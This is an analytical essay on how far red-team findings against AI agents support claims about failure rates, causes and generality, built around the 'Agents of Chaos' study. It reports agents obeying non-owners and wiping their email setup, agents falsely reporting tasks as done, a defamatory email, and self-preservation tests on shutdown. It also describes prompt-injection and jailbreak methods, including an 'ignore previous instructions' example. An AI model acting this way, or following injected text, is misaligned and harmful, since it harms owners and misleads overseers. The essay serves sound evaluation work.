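# What red-team findings on one insecure AI deployment can and cannot show in general

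## What an AI agent is made of and what red-teaming it involves

An AI agent is a language model together with software that lets it use tools, such as email, files and a command line, so it can carry out tasks as well as write about them. Researchers often test agents by red-teaming, or deliberately trying to make a system fail to find its weaknesses. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) reports on a laboratory in which twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to make six agents fail. In one of its eleven main cases, an agent wiped its own email setup after someone other than its owner asked it to keep a secret and then to delete the email that contained it.

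That failure could come from the language model, the software around it, the way the researchers set up the agent, or something true of AI agents in general. Depending on the cause, a company might retrain the model, rewrite the software, change a setting, or decide not to use agents for this kind of work.

### The layers of an agent

The model is the part of the agent that produces its text and decisions, and it is a trained language model. Its provider, the company that trains it, shapes how readily it complies with requests and when it refuses them. By itself, the model only takes in text and produces text.

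The framework is the software that connects the model to tools, memory and messaging channels. It passes text to the model, checks the output for a request to use a tool, runs the tool and feeds the result back, repeating this until the task ends. Shapira and colleagues used OpenClaw, an open-source framework that lets the user choose the model. The framework affects how capable an agent is as well as how safe it is. *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (Liu, 2026) cites an early demonstration in which GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model, rose from 48.1% to 95.1% on a coding test once developers ran it in an iterative loop. This was higher than the newer GPT-4 scored without a loop.

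Configuration covers everything the deployer sets: permissions, tools, written instructions, memory, channels, safeguards, and who may give orders. In OpenClaw, much of this is stored in plain text files that the framework adds to the model's input on every turn. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* could edit those files, including their own operating instructions, so a configuration could come to differ from what the deployer had written.

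The owner sets up and controls the agent. A non-owner is anyone else who can send it messages, whether a colleague, a customer or an attacker. When a red team tests a working agent, it attacks a deployment, which is one model in one framework with one configuration, used by particular people for a particular purpose.

The terminology for AI agents is unsettled. Hugging Face published *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) in response to practitioners' confusion over "harness" and "scaffold", two common words for the framework. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses "harness" for the system that processes inputs and manages tool calls, while its *Trustworthy agents in practice* uses it for the instructions and guardrails that the model operates under, which belong to the configuration. The sentence "the harness was at fault" could therefore refer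 to either the code or the settings.

Anthropic says that a well-trained model can still fail because of a badly configured harness, an overly permissive tool or an exposed environment. Anthropic sells models, so it has some interest in drawing attention to these other layers. But Liu, writing for the United Nations University, also concludes that testing the model alone is not enough to assess a deployed agent.

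### One message, step by step

Suppose a stranger sends an OpenClaw agent a direct message on the chat service Discord and asks for a list of the owner's recent emails. The message first reaches the gateway, the part of the framework that receives messages from every channel. According to OpenClaw's security guide, the default setting is "pairing", in which the stranger receives a code and the gateway ignores the message until the owner approves the sender. Without that approval, the model never receives the request, so its training makes no difference. The deployer can instead keep a fixed list of permitted senders, switch direct messages off, or open them to everybody.

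If the message gets through, the gateway assigns it to a session, the running conversation whose history the model will receive. The deployer chooses whether all senders share one session or each has a separate one. In a shared session, the model may have text from the owner's private exchanges in its input when it answers the stranger.

Next the framework assembles the prompt. OpenClaw's documentation of this loop lists a base prompt, descriptions of the agent's skills (downloadable extensions) and the deployer's own files. The framework also adds the conversation, and the model receives all of it as text. The files may name the owner, but Shapira and colleagues point out that the model cannot verify such a statement, which makes ownership easy to fake.

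The model then produces its first output, which might be a refusal, a question to the owner, or a call to the email tool. Training matters most at this step. Chance also matters, since the same input can lead to different outputs on different runs.

A tool call has no effect until the framework runs it, and the deployer's decisions also affect what the agent can do at this stage. An agent without access to the mailbox cannot list its contents, but an agent with an unrestricted command line can often work around a missing tool. The agent that wiped its email setup, for example, had a command line but no tool for deleting a single message.

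By default, OpenClaw runs commands on the host machine without asking for approval, which its maintainers defend as an intentional choice for an assistant with one trusted operator. The documentation is less clear about whether those commands run in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage they can do. The security guide describes sandboxing as opt-in, while a diagram in OpenClaw's *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)* labels a sandbox as the default. Readers of a study that used OpenClaw therefore need to know the settings in force at the time to tell whether the tools ran in isolation.

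The framework returns the tool's result to the model, which may call further tools before it writes a reply. That reply is weak evidence of what happened. Anthropic distinguishes the transcript of a test from its outcome, which is the final state of the environment. For example, an agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. In several cases in *Agents of Chaos*, agents reported a task as complete when the state of the system showed it was not.

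### Red-teaming, threat models and prompt injection

Red-teaming began in military war games and was used in cybersecurity before it reached AI (*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, 2025). A 2023 US executive order defined AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in ...". *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) cites that definition and adds that the version of a model a team can access influences what it finds. A model without its safety measures may reveal the most about underlying risks, but it does not represent the product the public will use.

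Red-teamers may imitate attackers or ordinary users who run into a failure by accident. Microsoft's team did both in its work with more than 100 products, which Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) draw on in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*. They regard harmful output as probably worse when an innocent user triggers it than when an attacker does.

A threat model states who might attack a system, what access they have, and what must be protected. In an example from Bullwinkel and colleagues, a program summarises a user's emails. The attacker is a scammer whose only access is sending the user an email, and the user's data and computer must be protected. The scammer hides an instruction in the email telling the program to ignore its previous instructions and show a malicious link. This is prompt injection, which means getting an agent to follow instructions hidden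 in material it was only meant to read. It works because language models often fail to distinguish their operator's instructions from the data they are processing.

Some authors use the term more broadly, for any message that manipulates a model. The narrow sense is more useful for diagnosis, because many agent failures involve no hidden text. OpenClaw's maintainers describe most of the failures they deal with as "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked". In the email-wiping case, for example, the non-owner made the requests openly, in conversation.

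### Benchmarks and attack success rates

A benchmark scores systems on a fixed set of tasks, each with defined inputs and a rule for success. Every system gets the same tasks, so the scores are easy to compare, but the tasks can only cover harms that somebody has already thought of. Red-teamers look for new harms and follow up whatever looks promising. This makes red-teaming good at finding them, but its results are hard to compare because two teams, or one team on two different days, will not have tried the same things. Bullwinkel and colleagues treat the methods as complementary, since a failure that a red team discovers can become a test item in the next benchmark.

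Red-teaming can also produce numbers, usually an attack success rate, which is the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal under stated conditions and scoring. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examine this measure for jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to comply with requests it should refuse. They argue that a success rate has a clear meaning only if the researchers specify what counts as success, which population of attack goals they are sampling from, and what resources the attacker has.

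The number of attempts is one such resource. Many studies count a goal as met if any one of several attempts works. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. One study that Chouldechova and colleagues examined used 392 responses per prompt. With *K* at 392 and *p* at 1%, the chance of at least one success is 98%, so the same model on the same prompt scores 1% or 98% depending on the counting rule.

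They also ran their own test on Llama 2 7B Chat, an older Meta model. An earlier study had sent it 160 undisguised requests once each and reported a success rate of 31%. Chouldechova and colleagues sent each request 50 times, at a setting that makes outputs more random, and counted a request as a success if any attempt worked. Their rate was 83%. The increase did not require a more sophisticated attack, though its size is inexact because the two studies used different judges (the person or program that decides whether an attack has worked).

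Judges can also distort rates by erring in different directions on different systems. In a worked example, two systems each fail in exactly half of all cases, and the judge is right about each system 80% of the time. Because of the judge's errors, the measured failure rates average 46% for one system and 60% for the other, so one appears safer when they are equally safe.

### What makes a deployment insecure

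A deployment is insecure if it lacks restrictions that its threat model requires. By this definition, whether a setting is secure depends on the circumstances. For example, letting an agent run commands without approval may be reasonable when only its owner can reach it, but reckless when strangers can.

People disagree about which threat model applies. OpenClaw's guide assumes one trusted operator for each gateway and rules out use by people who may be hostile to one another. If several people can message an agent with tools, the guide advises treating them all as having the same authority over those tools. OpenClaw's maintainers usually close reports that show only a prompt injection succeeding without bypassing an access control. By the guide's standard, the laboratory in *Agents of Chaos* was an unsupported use, because twenty researchers were free to attack agents belonging to others.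 Shapira and colleagues chose those conditions because they expect publicly deployed agents to face them.

There is some evidence that owners stray from the documented assumptions in practice. MITRE (2026), a US research organisation that catalogues attacks on AI systems, reports that a security researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control interfaces exposed on the public internet. Without the total number of installations, that count does not show how common the mistake is. OpenClaw's guide also acknowledges a gap in the single-operator assumption. An agent that takes orders only from its owner still reads web pages and emails written by other people, and any of these can contain an injected instruction.

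### Four kinds of claim

A report of a failure may make four separate claims, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Example from the email case | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | An agent can wipe its email setup at a non-owner's request. | One documented case, with its conditions |
| Rate | Agents do this in a certain share of such conversations. | Repeated trials on a defined set of cases |
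| Cause | It happened because of the model, or because of the open command line. | Comparisons that change one component at a time |
| Generality | Agents in other deployments would do it too. | Tests elsewhere, or a reason to expect the same mechanism there |

The first claim does not establish any of the last three. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that after a prompt has produced a harmful response, testers may still not know how likely it is to do so again, why it worked, or what other prompts would have a similar effect. Establishing one of the last three claims also doesn't establish the others. A team could measure precisely how often a failure occurs in one deployment without learning its cause, or trace the cause to a setting that hardly anyone else uses.

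Shapira and colleagues say they set out to establish that serious vulnerabilities exist, not to estimate failure rates. They leave the question of cause open, asking who was at fault in the email case and listing the non-owner, the agent, the owner, the framework's developers and the model's provider. They are less reserved about generality. Their abstract places the vulnerabilities in "realistic deployment settings", which implies something about deployments they did not test. Readers of such studies are left to judge how far findings from one insecure deployment can support claims about rate, cause and generality, and what further evidence each claim would need.

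## What one demonstrated failure proves, and what it says about frequency

Showing that a failure can happen takes much less evidence than showing how often it happens. Shapira and colleagues observe that proving a system robust usually requires extensive evidence, while proving it vulnerable requires "only a single concrete counterexample".

1. Someone claims that a system never does X under conditions C.
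2. The system did X under conditions C.
3. The claim is therefore false.

The argument is valid, and no number of trouble-free runs can make the claim true. But a reader of any given study still has to check whether anyone made the claim, whether the test took place under the conditions the claim covered, and whether X really happened.

### Checking the premises

The suppliers of the agents in *Agents of Chaos* did not promise that their products would never fail. OpenClaw's maintainers warned users in documentation from February 2026, around the time of the study, that there is no "perfectly secure" setup. Two of the six agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In that model's system card, the safety report that a developer publishes with a new model, Anthropic wrote that a low score for a behaviour in its audit is "not a strong guarantee" that the behaviour will never appear in real use.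 The audit covered about 100,000 queries, far fewer than a full deployment, so the company expected it to miss some very rare failures. Anthropic also reported that when the earlier Opus 4.5 used a web browser, 8.0% of attacks succeeded against the model alone and 1.4% succeeded with improved safeguards. One more successful attack would not contradict any of these statements. The agent that wiped its email setup ran on another company's model, Kimi K2.5, so its failure could not contradict a claim about Claude.

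A single failure can refute a strict guarantee, such as a promise that the gateway never forwards a message from an unapproved sender, or an unspoken assumption, such as an owner's belief that the agent will take orders only from them. It cannot refute a claim that a model rarely obeys strangers. A failure that nobody had thought of is useful even when there is no claim to refute. Shapira and colleagues consider their main contribution to be the routes to harm they identified, more than the failures themselves.

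A demonstrated failure refutes a claim about the version and settings in use at the time. OpenClaw's guide rules out the kind of use the laboratory made of it, so the breaches don't contradict the maintainers' position, but they do refute the claim that the same setup is safe among strangers. The laboratory upgraded OpenClaw on 10 February, partway through the study, and the agents could rewrite their own instructions. One of the eleven cases, in which an agent emailed a defamatory accusation to its contacts, took place after the two weeks had ended. Each case therefore needs its own record of the version and settings.

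It can be hard to establish whether a reported failure really happened when a program does the scoring. *Agentic Security* (2026), a paper on automated penetration testing, describes a test that reported a large number of successful jailbreaks. When people read the outputs, they found that most were refusals that had triggered the scorer by quoting the harmful phrase. According to the paper, common pattern-matching scorers flag about 90% of real successes but also about 30% of harmless responses. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 attacks really succeed. Such a scorer would flag 45 of them, plus 285 of the 950 unsuccessful attacks, so only 14% of the successes it reported would be real.

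In *Agents of Chaos*, people examined the cases themselves, so this kind of error is unlikely, but others are still possible. The agent in the email case reported that it had deleted the secret, yet its owner found the message still in the mailbox on the provider's website. The case proves that an agent can cut off its own email access at a stranger's request, but not that a stranger can get an agent to destroy evidence.

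A failure can serve as a counterexample even if it never happens again. Reproducing it mainly guards against mistakes in the record. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition in which 464 people hid instructions in material that agents would read. The organisers reran 2,679 successful attacks, and many failed the second time, even against the model they had originally worked on. Because a model's output varies by chance, a failed rerun is weak reason to doubt a well-documented success.

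Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, quantifies how strongly a reproduced finding supports the claim that a model can produce a certain harmful output at all. If the testing procedure would wrongly report such an output with probability ε, a reproduced finding multiplies the odds that the model can produce it by 1/ε, or 100 if ε is 1%. A test that finds nothing barely changes those odds, because a model that produces the output very rarely would usually pass too.

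Results are hard to reproduce exactly in a live laboratory. The agents stored memories of earlier conversations, so anyone who repeated a request was sending it to a slightly different agent.

### Why ten breaches do not give a failure rate

Twenty researchers found at least ten significant security breaches in two weeks. The failure rate is unknown because Shapira and colleagues do not report the number of attempts. They say that they ran numerous iterations and did not document every unsuccessful attempt. Ten breaches in 50 attempts would be a rate of 20%, and ten in 5,000 would be 0.2%. It is also unclear what counts as one attempt. In the email case, the non-owner kept pressing over many messages and twice approved a reset of the agent's email setup, which could count as one attempt or a dozen.

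The researchers also learned as they went. Several tried to impersonate an agent's owner and failed before one found a method that worked, which was used again in the later defamation case. A rate measured in the first few days would therefore have differed from one measured at the end, even if the agents had stayed the same.

Publication adds another layer of selection. Shapira and colleagues chose cases that each illustrate a distinct mechanism, so the set over-represents variety and under-represents the most common outcomes, including those where nothing went wrong. They also did not define in advance what would count as a failure. The email case began as a test of whether the agent would reveal a secret. The agent did not reveal the secret's content, but it then failed in a way the researchers had not set out to test. Open-ended searching is good at finding unexpected failures, but if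 any bad outcome counts, the chance of finding one is much higher than the chance of any particular failure.

The competition illustrates how much the selection of attacks can affect a measured failure rate. Of all attempts against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.5% succeeded, compared with 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5. When Dziemian and colleagues reran only attacks that had already beaten at least one of the models, the rates rose about fivefold, to 45% and 2.5%, although the models were the same.

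Even with careful counting, a success rate depends on what counts as an attempt. The competition produced 8,648 successes from 271,588 chats, but participants submitted only 67,634 of their attacks for a verdict, after seeing how the agent had responded. The success rate is 3.2% of chats or 12.8% of submissions. Dziemian and colleagues use chats, and they warn against treating their rates as measures of security in real deployments. Their attackers could see the whole preceding conversation, knew exactly which action they had to trigger, and chose where to focus their effort.

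An earlier competition shows that the success rate of attacks can vary widely depending on what is counted. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models, and more than 62,000 of those attempts, or about 3.4%, succeeded. Yet the attackers got every model to commit every type of violation they were aiming for, so the rate is 100% when counted by type of violation. That rate describes what a large group of determined attackers eventually achieves, not how likely an average attempt is to succeed.

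Rates also depend on the task and on how long attackers keep trying. VentureBeat's report on the Claude Opus 4.6 system card gives a success rate of zero across 200 attempts in a coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, the rate was 17.8% for a single attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. If every attempt had had an independent 17.8% chance, the chance of at least one success would have reached 86% by the tenth. The slower climb suggests that attacks succeed easily in some scenarios and hardly ever in others, in which case the 17.8% average describes few of them.

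### What failed attacks add

Shapira and colleagues also describe five cases in which their attacks did not work as planned. Failed attacks supply part of the missing count of attempts needed to estimate how often attacks succeed, and they help show which requests a vulnerability does not cover. One agent refused to give a non-owner a Social Security number when asked for it directly, but disclosed the number when asked for the full email that contained it. The refusal and the disclosure together are more useful to a deployer than the disclosure alone, because they suggest that the agent responded to how the request sounded rather than to what it would reveal.

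A few refusals do not show robustness. Two agents, Doug and Mira, ran on the same model and had the same owner. When a researcher asked each to move a file, Doug refused and Mira complied. A tester who had tried only Doug would have found no failure.

Statisticians use the rule of three to put an upper bound on a system's failure rate after a run of refusals. If the system fails with probability *p* on each independent trial, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/*n*. The true rate could still be higher, but a system with a higher rate would fail at least once in more than 95% of such tests.

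In one of the unsuccessful attacks, an agent refused more than 14 variations on a message with fake markers of authority. Fourteen trials without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of about one in five. More trials without a failure narrow that range. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded against Anthropic's Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, which puts the upper bound on the failure rate at about 2.3%. For 520 trials without a failure, Kaur calculates an upper bound of 0.57%.

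These bounds are too optimistic when the trials are similar. Fourteen variations by one person on one idea are closer to one independent trial than to fourteen. Kaur applies a standard correction, which divides *n* by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of prompts in each family of similar prompts and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. With 25 prompts per family and a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts carry about as much information as 153 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 0.57% to roughly 2%.

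The bound also covers only the kind of case the testers sampled. *ASSERT* (2026), a paper on auditing generative AI, makes this point about measured rates in general. Collecting more transcripts in an audit reduces uncertainty about the population of cases it samples from, but a type of situation that never comes up in the audit cannot affect the rate.

### How far one result should shift a belief

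Kaur also asks how much a test result should change the mind of someone unsure whether a system is safe. The calculation compares the hypothesis of elevated risk, where each prompt produces a harmful output with probability *u*, with the hypothesis of acceptable risk, where that probability is a lower value, *s*. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observed result under elevated risk divided by its probability under acceptable risk. Multiplying the earlier odds of elevated risk by this ratio gives the new odds, so a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

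For a clean test of *n* prompts, the likelihood ratio is [(1 − *u*)/(1 − *s*)]^*n*. Kaur's main example uses 520 prompts, the size of the AdvBench benchmark, with harm rates of *u* = 0.001 and *s* = 0.0005, which gives a ratio of 0.77. Someone who began with even odds should lower the probability of elevated risk from 50% to 44%. Kaur measures evidence in bits, where one bit doubles or halves the odds, and this clean result provides 0.375 bits.

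Suppose that exactly one of the 520 prompts produces a harmful output. The probability of this under elevated risk is *n* × *u* × (1 − *u*)^(*n* − 1), and under acceptable risk it is the same with *s* in place of *u*. Dividing the first probability by the second gives (*u*/*s*) × [(1 − *u*)/(1 − *s*)]^(*n* − 1), or 1.54. That is 0.625 bits of evidence for elevated risk, enough to raise its probability from 50% to 61%. One harmful output is stronger evidence than none, but neither result should persuade anyone who was undecided.

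Kaur uses the term "evidential ceiling" for the largest shift in the odds that any one result can produce within a fixed testing budget. For a benchmark, the strongest evidence of safety is a run with no failures, so no outcome in this example could provide more than 0.375 bits in favour of safety. Relabelling or aggregating the results afterwards cannot raise that limit.

The balance between the two results depends on how common the harm is. The figures below, from Kaur, are all for a test of 520 prompts, with the acceptable rate at half the elevated rate.

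| Harm rate under elevated risk | Clean sheet, in bits | One harmful output, in bits | Hypothesis that one harmful output favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.779 | 2.772 | Acceptable risk |
| 0.5% | 1.882 | 0.879 | Acceptable risk |
| 0.1% | 0.375 | 0.625 | Elevated risk |
| 0.01% | 0.038 | 0.963 | Elevated risk |
| 0.001% | 0.004 | 0.996 | Elevated risk |

The two results carry equal weight at a harm rate of about 0.133%. Above that rate, a test with no failures is the stronger evidence, because a system with elevated risk would probably have failed at least once. Below it, even a risky system would often pass, so a pass is weak evidence. The rate at which the two results carry equal weight is inversely proportional to the number of prompts, and at 100,000 prompts it is about 0.0007%.

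In the top rows of the table, one harmful output counts as a sign of safety, which may look odd. At a rate of 1%, we would expect about five harmful outputs in 520 prompts if risk is elevated and between two and three if it is acceptable, so a single one fits acceptable risk better. Kaur is right that finding no harmful outputs at this rate provides 1.4 times as much evidence as finding one, but both results favor acceptable risk. The two results favor opposite conclusions, with finding none being the stronger evidence, only at rates between about 0.13% and 0.27%.

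The rarer a harm is, the more testing it takes to provide useful reassurance. Shifting the odds tenfold towards safety takes 458 prompts without a harmful output if elevated risk means a rate of 1%, and 46,049 if it means 0.01%. A single harmful output is also weak evidence about the rate. However rare the harm, one such output at most doubles the odds of elevated risk (one bit of evidence), because the two hypothesised rates differ only by a factor of two.

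### Attacks that succeed against everything

These calculations assume a fixed list of prompts, but red-teamers usually adapt. Kaur extends the method to adaptive attacks by replacing the harm rates with the chances that a whole attack campaign succeeds against an unsafe system and against a safe one. Suppose these are 90% and 10%. One failed campaign then gives 3.17 bits of evidence that the system is safe. A benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts to give as much evidence about a harm with a rate of 0.1%. By the same reasoning, one successful campaign multiplies the odds that the system is unsafe by nine.

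If the campaign succeeds 90% of the time against safe and unsafe systems alike, its outcome cannot help tell them apart, because the likelihood ratio is 1 whether it succeeds or fails. Testers cannot tell from an attack success rate alone whether this is the case. To find out, they need to run the same attacks on a system they already know is unsafe and on another they know is acceptable. Kaur says that laboratories often build known-unsafe systems but almost never report how often their attacks succeed against them.

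Finding a serious breach through open-ended attacks on an agent shows that the breach can happen in that deployment. But it does not show that the deployment is less safe than the alternatives if twenty motivated researchers with two weeks to spare would find a serious breach in almost any agent with an unrestricted command line. In both of the large competitions, participants broke every model they were given.

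Kaur's numbers do not carry over to a live case study, because most of the assumptions behind them fail there. The most important assumption is that trials are independent. After Doug warned Mira about the researcher's requests, Mira agreed to stop complying with them, so one interaction changed the likely result of the next. Kaur treats a campaign as a single trial however many messages it contains, because the attacker plans each message based on the last. Replicating a campaign means starting again with a different operator or random seed and no shared state. The researchers in *Agents of Chaos* shared agents and built on each other's methods, so their work amounts to far fewer trials than the number of messages they sent.

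The method also needs two hypotheses with fixed rates, for one kind of harm and one rule for scoring it. Shapira and colleagues were not trying to estimate a rate, so they had no reason to specify any of these, and the system changed during the study. Even for benchmarks, Kaur assumes the harm rates, and the success rates for campaigns are illustrative, not measured. The likelihood ratio of the *Agents of Chaos* findings is therefore unknown. It is still worth asking how often any successful attack would have worked on a system that everyone considers acceptable.

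### Comparing attack success rates

Researchers often report attack success rates to compare systems, or to compare attacks on the same system. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that such a comparison is meaningful if it meets two conditions. The underlying quantities must make sense to compare (conceptual coherence), and each reported rate must be a sound estimate of its quantity (measurement validity).

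Chouldechova and colleagues' main example of an incoherent comparison is the study that drew 392 responses to each request. The study reported a success rate of 89% for its own attack, Generation Exploitation, against Llama 2 13B Chat, compared with 31% for an established attack, and concluded that its own was more effective. But it judged its own attack by the most promising of 392 responses and the established attack by a single response. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing two-year survival under one medical treatment with three-year survival under another. A comparison between two systems would have the same flaw if one faced more attempts than the other.

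They also tested whether the new attack's method contributed anything beyond the extra tries. The attack varies the settings that control how randomly a model chooses its words. With one response per request, the success rate stayed at around 20% under almost all of these settings. With 49 responses per request, where any success counted, the rate rose as the settings became more random. The advantage came from combining varied responses with many tries, and changing the settings had little effect on its own.

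Measurement validity can fail because of the requests researchers choose. One study reported success rates above 80% in getting GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to break OpenAI's rules on political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues read the ten requests in that category and judged that answering only one of them would clearly break the rules. Seven were borderline and two were plainly acceptable, so a model could get a bad score by answering questions it was allowed to answer. Validity can also fail when the judges scoring the responses err differently on different systems. In one case that Chouldechova and colleagues cite, automatic judges often mistook a distinctive safe response from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one but rarely made that error with other models. They recommend that researchers publish the judge's error rates separately for each system.

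The competition run by Dziemian and colleagues came closer to a fair comparison. The organisers hid the models' names, and most models faced between 130 and 160 different attackers. But the conditions still varied. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the highest failure rate, ran with extended reasoning on, while most of the others ran with it off. Three models could not process images, so they were not tested on the scenarios in which an agent operates a computer screen, where Gemini's failure rate was highest, at 16.2%. Without those scenarios, Gemini would still have had the highest overall failure rate, but by a much smaller margin.

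*Agents of Chaos* provides much less evidence. Four of its agents ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6, with the two groups on separate Discord servers. The researchers chose which agents to approach and what to try on them, so a count of breaches per model would reflect those choices as well as any difference between the models.

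## Whether a failure comes from the model or from the deployment

Suppose a company runs an agent like the one that wiped its own email setup and wants to prevent a similar accident. It could switch to another model or remove the agent's unrestricted command-line access. To choose well, it needs to know what each change would do, which depends partly on the model's tendencies. A model can have tendencies that its current setup prevents from appearing.

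### Dispositions and what hides them

Philosophers call such a tendency a disposition. Their usual example is a glass that would shatter if struck, even if nobody ever strikes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) sets out the simplest analysis, under which an object is disposed to do M in circumstances C if and only if it would do M if C came about.

A fragile glass in packing material is a problem for the conditional analysis of dispositions. The glass would not break if someone struck the package, so the analysis implies that it is not disposed to break when struck. Many philosophers would say instead that the glass is as fragile as ever and that the packing masks its fragility. Objects can also mimic fragility. A styrofoam dish is not fragile, but it would mimic fragility if someone who hates the sound of styrofoam tore it apart whenever it was struck. Schlosser,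 in *Lewis’ conditional analysis of dispositions revisited and revised*, reports that philosophers widely reject the conditional analysis, mainly because of masking and a related kind of counterexample. Its defenders answer that the packed glass has lost the disposition to break when struck but still has the disposition to break when struck without packing.

Both positions support stating the circumstances when describing an AI agent's failure. A gateway that drops strangers' messages can prevent a failure without changing the model. The model might still follow a stranger's instructions if a message got through, and the failure can return as soon as someone changes the gateway's settings.

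Language models also vary from run to run, so a conditional with a yes-or-no answer describes their dispositions poorly. The philosophers Manley and Wasserman proposed that an object is disposed to behave a certain way under a condition if it would do so in a suitable proportion of the possible cases of that condition. This allows one object to be more disposed to break than another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it is difficult to decide how to count and weigh the cases, and red-teamers have the same difficulty when they choose which attacks to sample. A model's disposition is therefore its tendency to behave in a certain way across a range of circumstances that someone has to specify.

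### Ability, single acts and motive

*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) describes a capability as what a system can do and a propensity, or disposition, as what it tends to do. More capability generally helps a system succeed, but a system can have too much or too little of a propensity. For example, an agent can be so reluctant to follow requests that it ignores its owner, or so willing that it obeys strangers.

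Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, express this as a formula for the probability that a model succeeds at a task:

P(success) = *A* × σ(*a*(θ − *l*)) × σ(*a*(*u* − θ))

Here θ is the model's position on a scale such as risk aversion, and *l* and *u* are the lowest and highest positions that suit the task. The function σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1, *a* sets how sharply the probability of success falls near the limits, and *A* scales the peak to 1. Success is certain in the middle of the band and about 50% likely at either edge. If *u* is infinite, so no position is too high, the formula becomes a standard one for capability.

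Romero-Alvarado and colleagues warn that tests can confuse propensity with capability when some situations are harder than others. They therefore used easy questions, which a model would get wrong because of its leanings and not for lack of skill. The email case mixes propensity with capability, because the agent was willing to destroy its email setup for a non-owner but also had no tool for deleting a single message.

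One act is weak evidence of a disposition, because it shows that a failure can happen but not how often.

A model's disposition doesn't reveal its motive. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) describes a test in which a small model chooses between KEEP and STOP in made-up shutdown scenarios. The paper treats a preference for KEEP as behaviour that resembles self-preservation but does not demonstrate a motive or intention. Evidence about motive needs a more specific comparison. *Existential Indifference* (2026) describes a benchmark in which a model judges a proposed software upgrade, sometimes as the system facing replacement and sometimes as the candidate to replace it. If the model invents switching costs when it faces replacement but dismisses the same costs when it is the candidate, the benchmark counts this as self-preservation bias.

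### Changing one component at a time

To find out what a component contributed to a failure, a tester has to change it and hold everything else fixed. The tester would first restore the deployment as it stood before the failure, including the agent's memory, and run it many times to get a baseline failure rate. The tester would then change the model, the framework, the permissions and the instructions one at a time, restoring each before changing the next.

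| Change | If the failure becomes much rarer | If the rate stays about the same |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The original model was more disposed to fail in this setup | Both models share the tendency, or the setup produces the failure whichever of them runs |
| Framework | Something in the code contributed, such as how it labels senders | The differences between these two frameworks don't matter here |
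| Permissions | The old permissions made the harm possible | The agent has another route to the same harm |
| Instructions | The model follows the new wording in this situation | The model disregards the new wording, or the wording was never the problem |

When a tester changes an agent's permissions, the result depends on whether the tester counts attempts or completed harms. If the agent still tries to delete files and the system blocks it, the new permissions have only hidden the model's tendency to delete them. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents stop working when told to. It blocked the agents' task commands but still counted a proposed command as a failure to stop, so its rates measure attempts.

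The result also depends on where the replay starts. Restoring the conversation just before the failure puts the new model in a situation that the old model helped to create. In the email case, another model might have refused to keep the secret, and a replay that began with the request for deletion would miss that. Conversations replayed from the beginning soon diverge, however, and few may reach the critical request, so testers would learn most by replaying from both points.

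### Why blame may have no unique division

Suppose models A and B each face the same attacks in an open setup, which runs commands for anyone, and a locked setup, which runs them only for the owner. The failure rates are as follows.

| | Open setup | Locked setup |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40% | 0% |
| Model B | 5% | 0% |

Switching from model A to model B in the open setup lowers the failure rate by 35 percentage points. Keeping model A and locking the setup lowers it by 40. These reductions add up to 75 points, more than the 40 there were to remove, because many of the failures would disappear under either change.

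If the company makes the changes one at a time, the reduction credited to each depends on the order. Switching models first removes 35 points, and locking the setup then removes the last 5. Locking the setup first removes all 40, leaving none for the switch to remove. Averaging over the two orders gives the Shapley value from game theory, which credits 17.5 points to the model and 22.5 to the setup. This is a reasonable convention for dividing credit, but no experiment could show that it is correct.

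If a company instead starts with model B in the locked setup, switching to model A adds nothing to its failure rate, and opening the setup adds 5 points. If it tests each change separately, finds both acceptable and makes both, its failure rate will be 40%.

The effect of changing the model depends on the setup, which statisticians call an interaction. No single share of the failure can therefore be attributed to the model, but more specific questions can be answered. A deployer who has to keep the setup open can cut failures by 35 points by switching to B. A provider that wants to know whether A needs retraining should test it in the open setup, because the lock hides the difference between the models.

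### The Agents of Chaos cases

Shapira and colleagues do not report rerunning any of their eleven cases with a different model, framework or set of permissions. Comparing their Kimi agents with their Claude agents doesn't isolate the effect of the model, because the attacks differed too. For example, Doug and Mira, which ran on Claude, rejected an email from someone claiming to be their real owner, while Ash, the agent that wiped its email setup, ran on Kimi and accepted an impostor on Discord. But some cases contain a partial comparison, and in others the way the failure happened partly shows whether the model or the deployment caused it.

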